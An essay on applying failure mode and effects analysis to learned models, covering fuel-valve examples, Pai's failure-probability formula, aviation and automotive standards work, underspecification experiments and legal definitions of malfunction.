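# What Counts as a Failure Mode of a Learned Model Without a Specification

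## Failure and failure mode in conventional engineering

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a method for predicting how each part of a product could fail, why, and what would happen next. A team of engineers goes through the design component by component and lists each way of failing on its own line of a table. Serious failures then lead to a design change, a backup, a test or an inspection. The US Department of Defense's standard for military equipment, *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980), gives the first purpose of the analysis as finding catastrophic failures early enough for designers to remove them.

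Every line of the table depends on knowing what the component is for. A pump that delivers no water has failed because its purpose is to deliver water. Failure is harder to identify in a learned model, because its behaviour comes from examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote, and often no document specifies what it should do with each input. The vocabulary of FMEA was developed for hardware (the Department of Defense excluded software from the scope of its standard), so it helps to start with hardware, where the terms work well.

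### One valve, line by line

NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) uses the example of an engine's fuel valve and the actuator that moves it. The valve's function is to open on command and let fuel pass, and one of its failure modes is "unable to open". The Department of Defense defines a failure mode as the manner by which one observes a failure, so this entry describes what an observer would find at the valve. The analyst records the cause in a separate column; here, it might be that the actuator's stem binds. The local effect, on the valve itself, is that it stays shut. One level up, no fuel leaves the assembly of valve and actuator. The end effect, on the whole machine, is that the engine gets no fuel. The analyst then grades the failure mode by its worst potential consequence, on a scale from "catastrophic" (death, or loss of the aircraft) to "minor" (an unplanned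 repair).

Which column an event belongs in depends on whose table it is. NASA lays out four events from the fuel system as each engineer would enter them:

| Event | Whole fuel system | Valve and actuator together | Valve | Actuator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fuel flows when required | cause | failure mode | effect | |
| Valve unable to open | | cause | failure mode | effect |
| Actuator stem binds | | | cause | failure mode |
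| Actuator stem corrodes | | | | cause |

Whether an event is a failure mode depends on which element the engineer is analyzing. "Valve unable to open" is a failure mode for the engineer who designs the valve, a cause for the engineer responsible for the assembly, and an effect for the actuator's designer. The American and German car industry associations, AIAG and VDA, included these levels in the joint FMEA handbook they published in 2019. As Rowzee (2020) describes it in *Understanding AIAG-VDA's FMEA Process and Approach*, the analyst places the failure mode at the element in focus, the effect one level up and the cause one level down. Rowzee objects that most design-related causes arise at the interfaces between elements, and an analyst who looks for causes only in the parts below will tend to miss them.

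Engineers list a part's failure modes separately, rather than just writing "valve fails", because the modes can have very different effects on the system. In a NASA example, two identical valves operate in parallel through two phases. At least one valve must open in each phase, and both must be shut at the end of each. In any phase, a valve has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing to open and a 2 in 10,000 chance of failing to close. A valve that fails to open does no harm on its own, since the other one supplies the flow, but a valve that fails to close causes the system to fail. The chance of system failure from a single valve is therefore two valves times two phases times 2 in 10,000, or 8 in 10,000. An analyst who counted every valve failure as a system failure would get 12 in 10,000.

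The gap is much larger in another of NASA's examples, where two amplifiers work in parallel and each fails with probability 1 in 1,000. Counting every amplifier failure as a system failure gives a system failure probability of about 2 in 1,000. But 90 per cent of the failures are "open" failures, which the other amplifier covers for, and excluding them lowers the figure to 2 in 10,000. Half of that comes from a single category, "other", which groups 28 rarer modes that the analyst has not examined and treats as critical out of caution. Even for hardware, then, the result depends partly on how finely the analyst divides the failure modes.

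### Faults, errors and correct service

Computing has a more careful vocabulary for the path from cause to failure. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a system's function as what people intend it to do, and its service as its behaviour as its users perceive it. Service is correct when it implements the function. A failure is the event in which the service departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error.

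A programming mistake shows how a fault can lead to an error and then a failure. If a programmer types a plus sign instead of a minus sign, the program contains a fault, which stays dormant until an input makes the program run that line. The fault then becomes active and puts a wrong number in memory, which is an error. If the program overwrites the number before using it, the error causes no failure, and Avižienis and colleagues stress that many errors end this way. If the number reaches the screen, the service has failed. If the program is a component of a larger system, its failure is a fault in that system and the chain starts again, as in the valve example.

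Engineers do not all use "fault" and "failure" in the same way. NASA uses "fault" as the broader term, which includes every failure. Its example is a relay that closes at the wrong time because something upstream sent it a voltage at the wrong time. The event is a fault because the circuit is now in a bad state, but the relay performed its function and has not failed. The same is true of a drawbridge that opens because its attendant gave the command too early. Whatever these events are called, when a component does its job on a bad input, the failure is attributed to whoever or whatever supplied the input.

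Avižienis and colleagues define failure against a system's function rather than its functional specification, the document that describes that function. A service can therefore fail either because it breaks the specification or because the specification did not describe the function adequately. Suppose the specification for the fuel valve requires it to open within half a second but sets no lower limit. A supplier delivers a valve that opens in a hundredth of a second, and the surge of pressure cracks a pipe. The valve met the specification, but nobody who wanted fuel delivered safely to an engine would call this correct service. Avižienis and colleagues would call the missing limit a specification fault, in this case one of omission. People may recognise such a failure only afterwards, from its consequences. Avižienis and colleagues acknowledge that failures "can be subjective and disputable"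 and may take judgement to identify.

The Department of Defense's standard instead requires the contractor to state what constitutes a failure of each item, in terms of performance parameters and allowable limits for each specified output. Two inspectors with that statement and a flow meter should agree on whether a valve has failed, but they can't discover from the statement alone that its limits were badly chosen. A valve can have both a written limit for everyday use and a shared understanding of its purpose to fall back on when the limit turns out to be wrong. The definition by function matters more for a component that has a purpose but no adequate written limits, because it still allows us to say that the component has failed, although it doesn't specify who decides.

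### The seven function failures and their units

In the AIAG and VDA handbook, function analysis is the third step and failure analysis the fourth, according to VDA QMC's *AIAG and VDA-FMEA-Handbook* (2023), a white paper from the handbook's German publisher. The handbook has become a common reference in the car industry, and SAE International, the American engineering society, includes material from it in its own standard, *Potential Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA) Including Design FMEA* (2021).

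The handbook lists seven ways a function can fail, to help the team think of failure modes. *Extending the function failure modes taxonomy for intelligent systems with embedded AI* (Campean, Yildirim and colleagues, 2024) gives the list with short explanations. The right-hand column below applies the list to an imaginary requirement that the fuel valve pass 2.0 ± 0.1 litres per second, starting within half a second of the command and continuing until the command ends.

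| Function failure | Gloss | The fuel valve |
|---|---|---|
| No function | inoperable, or fails suddenly | 0 litres per second after the command |
| Partial function | loss of performance | 1.4 litres per second from the first day |
| Degraded function | loss of performance over time | 2.0 when new, 1.7 after a year |
| Intermittent function | starts and stops at random | flow jumps between 2.0 and 0 |
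| Unintended function | operates without a command, or at the wrong time | 2.0 litres per second with no command |
| Exceeding function | operates above the acceptable threshold | 2.6 litres per second |
| Delayed function | operates after the intended interval | 2.0 litres per second, three seconds late |

The list is meant to prompt ideas and is not presented as complete. The Department of Defense had published a similar list in 1980. It included premature operation, failure to stop on time, loss of output and a few others, and its last entry covered anything unique to the system. It had no separate entry for too much output.

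Engineers often sum up the use of the seven in a rule, reported by Campean and colleagues, that a failure mode is measured in the same unit as the function. The valve's function is a flow in litres per second, so its partial failure is a lower flow in litres per second, and its delay is the number of seconds beyond the half-second allowed. Campean and colleagues conclude that the team needs a functional description detailed enough to state the requirements as quantities before it can do a sound failure analysis.

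Much of the table depends on the specification "2.0 litres per second, give or take 0.1". If it said only "enough fuel", some rows could still be filled in, because a valve that passes nothing has failed on any reading. The rows for partial, degraded and exceeding function could not, or at least two engineers could fill them in differently, because the specification would no longer set the point at which less becomes too little. NASA argues that people agree on failure more readily than on success. Its example is that there is little dispute about an aircraft that crashes, but more about one that flies a bit slower than its buyers hoped. That seems right for crashes and for valves that don't open, but NASA also concedes that a valve that opens partway is difficult to model, since "partway" covers a continuous range.

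### A component that learns from examples

Mathematically, a learned model is a mapping *f* from a set of possible inputs *X* to a set of possible outputs *Y*. For a model that detects a certain road sign, *X* might be every image a camera could deliver and *Y* the two answers "sign" and "no sign". Instead of writing *f* by hand, people collect images and label each one with the answer they take to be right. For object detection, a person draws a box around each object in each training image and names the object, according to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025). A learning algorithm then adjusts *f* until its outputs on these examples mostly agree with the labels, and the engineers use *f* on unlabelled images.

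Engineers hope that *f* also gives the right answers there. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, defines this ideal formally. Let *g* be the true function, which assigns each input its correct output. Then *f* is correct if *f*(*x*) = *g*(*x*) for every *x* in *X*. But *g* is usually unknown. If the engineers had it in a usable form, they could program it and skip the learning. Instead, they have a finite set of labelled examples. The National Academies treat those data as the specification of correct functioning, and add that it will always be incomplete because nobody can collect every possible input. The labels can also be wrong, because an annotator can leave out a box or choose the wrong name.

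Two further terms describe the conditions of use. The operational design domain describes the inputs or circumstances for which the engineers built the model, such as daylight and clear weather. The input distribution describes how often each input turns up. Pai points out that a model that no longer learns after its release is deterministic, so the same input always produces the same output, right or wrong. A valve, by contrast, may open one day and stick the next. If *f* gives a wrong answer for some image, it will give that answer every time, and how often users meet the mistake depends only on how often such images come up. The same model can therefore have a low rate of wrong outputs in one place and a high rate in another. The National Academies describe this happening when a medical imaging system trained on data from a university hospital is used at another hospital with a very different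 mix of patients.

Pai's own example, an emergency braking system for aircraft, is useful because the learned part is small and its purpose is clear. While the aircraft taxis, a forward-facing camera films the ground ahead, and a neural network (a common kind of learned model) checks each image for the No Entry signs that mark restricted areas of an airport. A confirmation step accepts a sign if enough results in a short run of images are positive. A controller then alerts the crew, who are supposed to be watching for the signs themselves but may be distracted.

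Much of the FMEA table is easy to fill in. For the network and its confirmation step taken together, Pai names two malfunctions: confirming a sign where there is none and failing to confirm one that is there. The effect of the second, one level up, is that the crew gets no alert, and the end effect may be an aircraft on ground where it should not be. The cause, one level down, is too many missed images in the run. A single missed image may have no effect, like the wrong number that the program overwrites before anyone sees it.

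The difficulty starts with the network's line, where the function column should hold something as specific as the valve's 2.0 litres per second. The obvious entry is "Detect No Entry signs", which Pai keeps workable by assuming that the camera is in order and that nothing else in the scene could pass for such a sign. Images from a real airport are less tidy. In one, the sign is so far away that it covers only a handful of pixels. In another, snow hides half of it. In a third, the sign is clear, but the annotator missed it and labelled the image "no sign". Suppose the network outputs "no sign" for all three. This output matches the label in the third case and may or may not match a careful human observer's judgement in the first two, but it does not help to warn the crew in any of them. The entry "Detect No Entry signs" does not specify which of these the network was supposed to do, so it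 does not settle what counts as a failure.

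## Whether a learned model can fail at all

Some engineers would leave the network's row out of the table because they think a trained model can be badly designed but cannot fail. It would then have no failure modes to list and no failure rate to put beside them. If they are right, the missed sign in the snow is evidence about the people who built the network, and FMEA is the wrong tool for dealing with it.

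### The argument, step by step

The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. A failure is an event. At some moment, an item that was performing its function stops performing it.
2. A trained model that no longer learns does not change. It is a fixed list of numbers, and use does not wear them down.
3. So whatever the model gets wrong today, it would also have got wrong on the day of its release.
4. A defect that was there from the start is a design fault. The model may have many of those, but nothing in it ever fails.
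5. A failure rate counts failures over time or over uses, so an item without failures has no failure rate.

A valve opens on Monday and sticks on Tuesday because its stem has corroded. An engineer can date that failure and, given enough valves, estimate how many to expect per thousand hours. It also snows on Tuesday, and a sign-detection network outputs "no sign" for an image of a half-covered sign, although the network itself has not changed since Monday.

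A static model indeed doesn't change, but the definition of failure as an event inside the item is weak. Avižienis and colleagues define failure as an event in the service the item delivers, so the mistyped plus sign causes a failure only when the wrong number reaches the screen, however long the typo has been in the program. By that definition, the network's service fails on Tuesday, when the crew needs a warning and gets none. The car industry's list of function failures can also cover defects that were there from the start, such as the partial function of a valve that never passed enough fuel.

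An item can stop performing its function without changing. Suppose a network finds every painted sign in an airport, but finds none of the illuminated signs that later replace them. People may disagree about whether the network is at fault, but the fact that its parameters haven't changed doesn't settle the question.

### The same argument about software

The same argument applies to any program, and engineers have had this dispute about software for decades. Civil aviation practice sides with the sceptics. For hardware, as Pai explains, safety assessors set an upper limit on the average probability of a harmful event, such as 1 in 1,000 per flight hour for an event with minor effects. The standards for software deliberately avoid failure probabilities. They require a development process that finds and corrects errors, with more rigour the more harm the software could do. When assessors draw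 a fault tree, a diagram that traces an unwanted event back to combinations of causes, they assign probabilities to hardware failures and leave out programming errors.

This has a practical reason that doesn't depend on the meaning of "failure". A tester needs about 3/*p* trials without an event to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its probability is below *p*. For a probability of 1 in 1,000 per hour, that is about 3,000 failure-free hours. For one in a billion per hour, the usual limit for a catastrophic failure of an airliner, it is about 3 billion hours, or 340,000 years. An assessor could therefore believe that software has a failure rate and still see no point in asking for it.

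### Types and copies

The philosophers Luciano Floridi, Nir Fresco and Giuseppe Primiero develop a version of the sceptical view in *On Malfunctioning Software* (2015). They distinguish a type, or design, from its tokens, the individual copies, and separate two kinds of malfunction. An artefact dysfunctions when a token sometimes or always does not do what it is supposed to do. It misfunctions when it may do its job but also has unintended and undesirable effects. They conclude that software, understood as a type, can misfunction in a limited sense but, unlike other technical artefacts, cannot dysfunction.

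If the fuel valve sticks on one aircraft in a fleet of 200, that valve departs from its design, and the other 199 show what it should have done. The sign detector is the same file on every aircraft, so the snowy image would produce "no sign" on all 200, and no copy would be defective by comparison with the rest. If a computer on one aircraft corrupts a number in its memory, that copy will behave differently, but then the hardware has failed.

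This distinction matters for the remedy, because a mechanic can replace a stuck valve with a good one, but reinstalling the detector would not fix its error. It is less useful for deciding whether the output is a failure, because "what it is supposed to do" is ambiguous for a learned model. If the design is the list of learned numbers, every copy carries it out perfectly and no output could count as a failure. If the design is the intention that the network should find signs, all 200 copies depart from it in the same way. Floridi, Fresco and Primiero would call that a mistake in designing rather than a dysfunction of the software, which is a reasonable use of "dysfunction". An FMEA team would still want it in the table, because design FMEA, one of the kinds that SAE International's standard covers, exists to find weaknesses that every unit shares.

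### How a fixed set of mistakes produces a rate

Someone who accepts that the model never changes can still assign it a failure rate, because the inputs it receives from the world vary randomly.

Pai turns this into a formula. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that the next input is *x*. Let *w*(*x*) be 1 if the model's output for *x* is wrong, that is, if *f*(*x*) differs from the correct output *g*(*x*), and 0 if it is right. Then

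probability of failure = Σ *w*(*x*) · *p*(*x*),

where the sum runs over every input *x* in *X*. In words, add up the probabilities of all the inputs that the model gets wrong. The result is the share of wrong outputs in an endless series of inputs drawn at random from that distribution.

Two imaginary airports show how it works. The table covers only images with a No Entry sign and assumes, for simplicity, that the network treats images of the same kind alike.

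| Kind of image | Network's output | Share at a mild airport | Share at a snowy airport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear view | sign | 90% | 70% |
| Rain | sign | 7% | 15% |
| Low sun behind the sign | no sign | 2.9% | 3% |
| Snow over half of the sign | no sign | 0.1% | 12% |

The probability of failure is 3 per cent at the mild airport (2.9 plus 0.1) and 15 per cent at the snowy one. Pai derives a limit of 10 per cent of images for this detector, so the same detector would meet the requirement at the mild airport but not at the snowy one.

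The formula also connects safety engineering to generalisation error, the machine-learning term for a model's average loss (a penalty for each output) on inputs from the real distribution. Pai proves that for a model with two possible outputs, and a penalty of 1 for a wrong output and 0 for a right one, the generalisation error equals the probability of failure. The proof starts from the average penalty over all pairs of an input and its correct output, weighted by the probability of each pair. Since the penalty depends only on the input, one can add up the probabilities of the pairs that share an input, which leaves *p*(*x*) and gives the formula above. This step needs each input to have a single correct output, which is not obvious for a sign that covers a handful of pixels. Developers can therefore estimate the probability of failure from the share of test images that the network gets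 wrong, provided that the test images resemble those in use and come in the same proportions.

So the 3 per cent depends on both the model and the airport, just as a valve's failure rate depends on its surroundings. But a valve moved to the coast corrodes over months and an inspector can see the rust, whereas the network's rate can jump with the first snowfall, with no change in the file for an inspector to find. Pai's answer is to describe the operational design domain carefully and to state the rate for a period in which engineers expect the input distribution to stay stable, since the rate may mean very little outside that period.

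### Mistakes that come together

Random hardware failures are often close to independent of each other, but the sceptics are right that a fixed model's mistakes are not, and the single number does not show this. Pai's confirmation step uses 12 consecutive images and rejects the sign if the network misses it in at least seven. If each image had an independent 10 per cent chance of a miss, seven or more misses would occur about 5 times in 100,000. But the 12 images show the same sign in the same weather. In the extreme case, the network misses one sign in ten in all 12 images and never misses the others. Its miss rate per image is still 10 per cent, but the confirmation step now rejects one sign in ten, when the limit in the safety assessment is 2 in 10,000.

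Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent, but argues that the calculation only sets requirements and that engineers must then test the finished component on realistic, correlated sequences. That seems right, but it means the rate per image cannot by itself establish that the system is reliable.

Backups have the same problem. If two valves each fail to open 1 time in 10,000, and their failures are independent, both fail 1 time in 100 million. But two copies of the detector that receive the same image give the same wrong output, so the second copy adds nothing. In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks developers who duplicate a function for reliability to check that the errors of the two items are uncorrelated.

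### The dispute in aviation

SAE International and EUROCAE, which develops aviation standards in Europe, have run a joint committee on AI since 2019. In August 2023, Pai (2023) asked the System Safety mailing list whether learned models have failure modes or failure rates, in a message titled *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates*. Pai reported that the topic was already controversial in the committee, where people were taking the same two sides as they had over conventional software. EASA had accepted failure modes and failure rates for learned models in draft guidance. Pai thought this contradicted EASA's position that software has neither.

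EASA kept both ideas in the 2024 version. It expects developers to draw up a taxonomy of the learned component's failures and to identify its possible failure modes and how to detect them. Where the safety assessment needs numbers, the performance metrics should give a conservative estimate of each failure mode's probability. For some providers of air navigation services, EASA also lists a failure mode and effects analysis of the learned item among the steps.

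EASA describes one way to get the probabilities, which is to measure the model's error on the available data, add a margin for how much worse it may do on new inputs, and work out how later processing changes the result. EASA warns that these errors are averages. It concedes in a footnote that relating probability in machine learning to safety analysis is "challenging" and needs further investigation.

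Pai's charge of inconsistency has some force, because an ordinary program with a bug also gives wrong outputs for a fixed set of inputs, so the formula gives it a failure rate too. But engineers have other evidence about ordinary software. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the existing standards assume explicitly specified behaviour that engineers can trace from requirement to code. Testers can also measure how much of the code their tests have exercised. In a neural network, every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can reach 100 per cent coverage while establishing almost nothing. Because these methods work less well for neural networks, an error rate is much more useful there. EASA's position makes more sense as a choice of evidence than as a theory of what software is.

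The policy also avoids the problem of the 340,000 years, because for now EASA will not accept learned components at the two most demanding assurance levels, where the tolerable rates would be hardest to measure. Pai's fault tree for the braking system is an example of the mixed practice. Pai assigns a probability to the learned component but none to the conventional code in the controller and the flight warning system. Pai calls this a departure from normal practice and labels the learned component's event "insufficient performance" to distinguish it from random hardware failure.

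The wording of the joint committee's own standard, which will be numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is closer to the sceptics' position. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the seventh draft, treats a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. It treats only the supporting hardware as random. But the committee also calls its approach performance-based and equates safety in machine learning with "performance at thresholds and error acceptance".

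These statements are compatible only if "correct" means something weaker than it does for Pai, who requires the right output for every possible input. A detector that misses 3 per cent of sign images would not be correct in Pai's sense, but it could meet a requirement that allows it to miss 10 per cent. The committee appears to keep the language of software for the model as a whole and to write the acceptable error rate into the requirement. The draft also does not cover the two most demanding assurance levels.

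After a first ballot at SAE drew about 1,800 comments, the committee aimed to publish in June 2026 but missed that date. EUROCAE (2026) still listed ED-324 as under development in its annual report that month. The standard was still a draft in late October, with a new target of 31 December 2026, according to the working group's page (EUROCAE, *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*), so the wording on correctness could still change.

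EASA's work is also unfinished. In June, EASA (2026) released for comment a proposed third issue of its guidance, which would extend it to more techniques and more highly automated systems. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that EASA's first proposed regulations on AI were still awaiting responses to public comments in September.

### When the same input gives different outputs

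The sign detector's output for a given image is fixed, so it is poorly described by EUROCAE's statement that AI systems, unlike other avionics software, have "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities". Bezzecchi and colleagues are more accurate when they write that the outputs of learned systems are "neither random nor unpredictable". But EUROCAE's description does fit language models as they are usually run, and one step of the sceptics' argument does not apply to them.

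A language model produces text one piece at a time, usually a word or part of one. The network calculates a probability for every possible next piece, given the text so far. A separate step then draws one piece at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. The network's calculation is essentially a fixed function, like the detector's, but the random draw means that the same question can get a right answer one time and a wrong one the next. Developers can remove the draw by always taking the most probable piece, but small differences may remain because computers round numbers as they add them, and the order of addition can depend on how many other requests they are processing. A tiny difference in a total can then change which of two almost equally probable pieces ranks higher.

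A model that gives a wrong answer today could therefore have given the same answer on the day of release, but it might not have. In other respects the sceptics' account still holds. Nothing has worn out, and every copy of the model has the same probabilities, so Floridi, Fresco and Primiero could still attribute the defect to the type.

Pai's formula needs only a small change, which is to let *w*(*x*) be the probability that an output drawn for input *x* is wrong, instead of 0 or 1. This matters in practice because very different models can then have the same failure rate. Suppose one model always gets the same 3 per cent of yes-or-no questions wrong, and another has a 3 per cent chance of error on every question. If users ask each question three times and take the majority answer, the first model's failure rate stays at 3 per cent, while the second's falls to about 0.3 per cent if the draws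 are independent. A test that asks each question only once cannot distinguish the two models.

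## Intended function when no specification was written

Every failure rate calculated so far depends on someone being able to say which outputs are wrong. Pai's formula can't be used without a correct output *g*(*x*) to compare with the model's. Another argument against failure modes for learned models is that, although a missed sign is an event with a date, people give these models tasks for which no correct output exists.

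### The argument from the missing rule

1. A specification settles, for any permitted input, whether an output is acceptable.
2. Engineers use machine learning for tasks where nobody can write such a statement.
3. So a learned model has no specification.
4. An output can be incorrect only if it breaks a specification.
5. So no output of a learned model is incorrect, and the model cannot fail.

The first three steps have respectable support. Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021), in *Feature Interactions on Steroids*, write that engineers use machine learning because they have no specification. Their example is a system that writes captions for photographs. Its developers had many photographs with good captions, but no rule for what makes a caption correct. Human judges rated the results and could disagree. Kästner and colleagues contrast this with tax software, where a return is either right or wrong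 and a program that got 98 per cent of returns right would have a bug.

Specifications for ordinary software are mostly informal, partial or unwritten, but engineers could in principle supply one on demand, which they can't do for a learned model. If two programmers disagree about how a module should round a deduction, they can look up the rule, or agree on one, and then say which module is at fault.

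A captioning system described one photograph as "A blender sitting on top of a cake", although there was no blender in it. The system consisted of three learned models. The first detected a blender, with fairly low confidence. The second built the sentence from the detected words and ranked it 108th out of 500. The third compared the sentences with the photograph and chose that one. All three contributed to the mistake, but no document specified which of them should have prevented it.

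Defining a component's failure as whatever makes the whole system's output worse doesn't help, because correcting a component's output can make the system's output worse. In another case that Kästner and colleagues recount, the system described a teddy bear on top of a computer in a photograph that contained no computer. When researchers corrected the first model's list of objects by hand, the caption got worse, describing a person wearing glasses and holding a teddy bear.

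### Where the argument goes wrong

Step 2 holds for many tasks, but whether a rule exists depends on the task, not on how engineers built the component. If someone trained a network on a million old tax returns, tax law would still determine which of its outputs were wrong. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) make the same distinction in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*. They say the car industry's safety standard can require engineers to program any function they can fully specify, but should relax its demand for a complete specification when they can't write one, as with recognising pedestrians.

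Salay and colleagues suggested that "pedestrian" may be impossible to specify completely, because people understand such categories partly through examples. But they also listed requirements that engineers can write. Engineers can trace the abstract requirement "identify pedestrians" to the harm it should prevent, specify what the training and test images must contain, and state partial rules, such as that no pedestrian is more than nine feet tall. In *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025) surveyed the later literature and similarly concluded that a full specification is impractical but a partial one is feasible.

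The larger mistake is in the move from step 3 to step 5. Let *S*(*x*) mean that people's shared understanding of the task settles whether the output for input *x* is acceptable. The lack of a complete specification means that *S*(*x*) fails for at least one *x*. The conclusion follows only if *S*(*x*) fails for every *x*, and the blender is a counterexample, because people who could never define a good caption can see that this one is wrong.

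That also refutes step 4, at least for anyone who follows Avižienis and colleagues in defining failure against a system's intended function. Salay and colleagues held that a learned component has no complete specification, but also that engineers must assume it will periodically fail, so they did not draw the sceptical conclusion.

Inputs without an agreed answer still affect the rate of wrong outputs. Suppose a sign detector processes 1,000 images, and human observers agree on the answer for 900 of them. The detector is wrong on 80 of the 900. Its rate of wrong outputs is between 8 and 18 per cent, depending on how the analyst treats the other 100. The detector could therefore pass or fail a test with a limit of 10 per cent, like the one Pai derived for the airport detector. This uncertainty is a reason to report a range in the table rather than omit the detector.

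### Training data as the specification

If nobody can write the rule, the labelled examples might take its place. The National Academies treat them this way, while conceding that they are incomplete. By themselves, the labels determine the correct output only for images in the training set. A model that memorised those images and answered "no sign" to everything else would comply perfectly with the labels.

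Salay and colleagues pointed out that ISO 26262, the car industry's main standard for the safety of electronic systems, assumes that engineers have fully specified each component and can check it against its specification. A training set can't serve as that specification. Training doesn't check the model either, because the learning algorithm builds the model to fit the training examples.

The labels may not be stable either. Shahbeigi and Hawkins cite an experiment in which people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, their second labels matched their first for only 81 per cent of pages. If the labels were the specification, the specification would have changed for almost one page in five within a month, even though the task was the same.

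Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019), in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, proposed treating the test data as the requirements specification and the training data as the design specification. Developers usually collect one body of data and split it into training and test sets, so the test data reflect whatever they happened to collect. Kuwajima and colleagues wanted developers to decide first what conditions the model will encounter and in what proportions, then gather test data to match and set a required performance for each condition.

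In the example, 60 per cent of the data come from daytime and 40 per cent from night. The model must recognise at least 90 per cent of pedestrians by day and 85 per cent at night. If pedestrians appear in the same proportions as the data, a model that just meets both requirements recognises 88 per cent overall. A model that recognised 96 per cent by day and 76 per cent at night would also score 88 per cent, but it would breach the night requirement. The two requirements are a real specification of the model's performance because they set what share of pedestrians it may miss in each condition, though not which ones.

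### Models that score alike and behave differently

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022) found that a good score on test data often doesn't show that the developers have specified the behaviour they want. They call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data, meaning examples from the same source that the developers kept out of training. The models may still differ in ways that matter once people use them.

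To test this, the researchers trained 50 copies of an image classifier, ResNet-50, on the same photographs with the same procedure. The copies differed only in their random seed, a number that fixes chance details such as the model's starting values. On held-out photographs the copies were almost equally accurate, averaging 75.9 per cent correct with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. The researchers then ran stress tests, which test a model under conditions that the ordinary test leaves out. On heavily pixelated photographs the average fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, about 24 times its earlier value.

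Not every stress test separated the copies. On photographs of household objects in unusual positions, they all scored about equally badly, at roughly 26 per cent. This is a weakness of the whole procedure, so choosing a different copy would not help.

The same pattern appeared in 30 larger image models that shared most of their training, and in medical and language models. Ten models that graded retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease did about equally well on the standard test, but their performance differed more on images from a type of camera not used in their training data. Versions of the language model BERT with similar scores relied on gender stereotypes to different degrees, for instance when identifying who a pronoun referred to.

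The experiment is strong evidence that the data and the test score do not capture everything people want from a model. If they were the whole specification, all 50 classifiers would meet it, and misreading a pixelated photograph would not count as a failure, even though a developer who expected the model to cope with poor images would consider it one. The experiment is weaker evidence that nobody could state what they want, since the researchers had to put a further expectation into words each time they designed a stress test.

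### Malfunction and functional insufficiency

Car safety standards use two concepts to deal with a missing specification. ISO 26262, as quoted by Salay and colleagues, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm "caused by malfunctioning behaviour of the ...". This definition suits a brake controller whose software crashes, but it is awkward for a pedestrian detector that runs exactly as its developers built it and still misses someone.

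A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers these cases. It concerns functional insufficiencies, which are limits of a design or its specification that can cause harm even though nothing has broken. A triggering condition is a circumstance that exposes an insufficiency. If a detector was trained on images with hardly any wheelchair users, it has an insufficiency, and a wheelchair user crossing the road at dusk may be the triggering condition.

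ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), also known as ISO/PAS 8800, applies both concepts to AI. It extends ISO 26262 to deal with malfunctioning behaviour and ISO 21448 to deal with functional insufficiencies, and it adds a causal model of how insufficiencies arise. It also covers some components that ISO 21448 does not, such as an engine controller that uses AI to improve performance, because ISO 21448 concerns only functions that depend on awareness of the vehicle's surroundings.

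The table applies the distinction to four ways in which a car might miss the same pedestrian.

| Why the detector missed the pedestrian | Likely classification |
|---|---|
| A hardware fault corrupted one of the network's learned numbers | Malfunction |
| A programming mistake turned the camera image upside down | Malfunction |
| The training images included hardly anyone in a wheelchair | Functional insufficiency of the design |
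| Nobody decided whether a person on a skateboard counts as a pedestrian | Functional insufficiency of the specification |

Calling the last two cases insufficiencies lets engineers investigate a miss without finding a broken part or first agreeing on whether an unchanging model can fail. The term also points them towards remedies such as collecting more images, narrowing the conditions of use or completing the requirements. An engineer who looked only for a malfunction might stop after finding the hardware and code in order.

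But the distinction sorts misses by cause, and an observer on the road could not tell the four apart. An analyst who has to choose the label before filling in the failure mode must first know the cause. An insufficiency is also a lasting property of the design, whereas a miss is an event that people can date and count. In an FMEA table, "too few wheelchair users in training" belongs in the cause column, and the failure mode is still "does not report a pedestrian who is there".

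A company that used its FMEA only for malfunctions and analysed insufficiencies elsewhere could produce a misleading table. Suppose the detector misses 100 pedestrians in a trial, five because of hardware or code faults and 95 because of gaps in its training. The FMEA would cover only the five. It would be better to list missed pedestrians on one line, with both kinds of cause beside it.

The new term still requires a standard of judgement, because no one can call detection insufficient without some idea of how much would have been enough. A detector that misses a pedestrian 300 metres away in fog may be adequate for a delivery robot that travels at walking pace.

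### Legal definitions that fall back on intention

Lawmakers have had to define malfunction for products whose specifications they will never see, and they usually refer to what the product is intended to do. In the United States, section 803.3 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2021) defines a malfunction, for manufacturers reporting problems with medical devices, as a device's failure to meet its performance specifications "or otherwise perform as intended". The specifications include every claim in the device's labelling, and its intended performance refers to the use for which the company labels or markets it.

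The second half of the definition covers a device that meets its written limits and still doesn't do its job, like the fuel valve that opened so fast that it cracked a pipe. It also ties intention to what the company tells its customers, so a manufacturer cannot excuse a device by saying that its engineers privately expected less. The rules on monitoring devices after they go on sale put intended function before specifications. In those rules, the Code of Federal Regulations defines device failure as not performing or functioning as intended, including any deviation from the performance specifications or the intended use.

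For a learned model, the two halves can give different counts. Suppose a screening model's label claims that it finds 90 per cent of patients with an eye disease, and the model misses ten of 100 patients who have it. The model did what the label claimed, so by that measure it has not malfunctioned, but it may have malfunctioned ten times if judged by its purpose, which is to find the disease. The wording does not make clear whether the device's performance means its result for one patient or its record over many.

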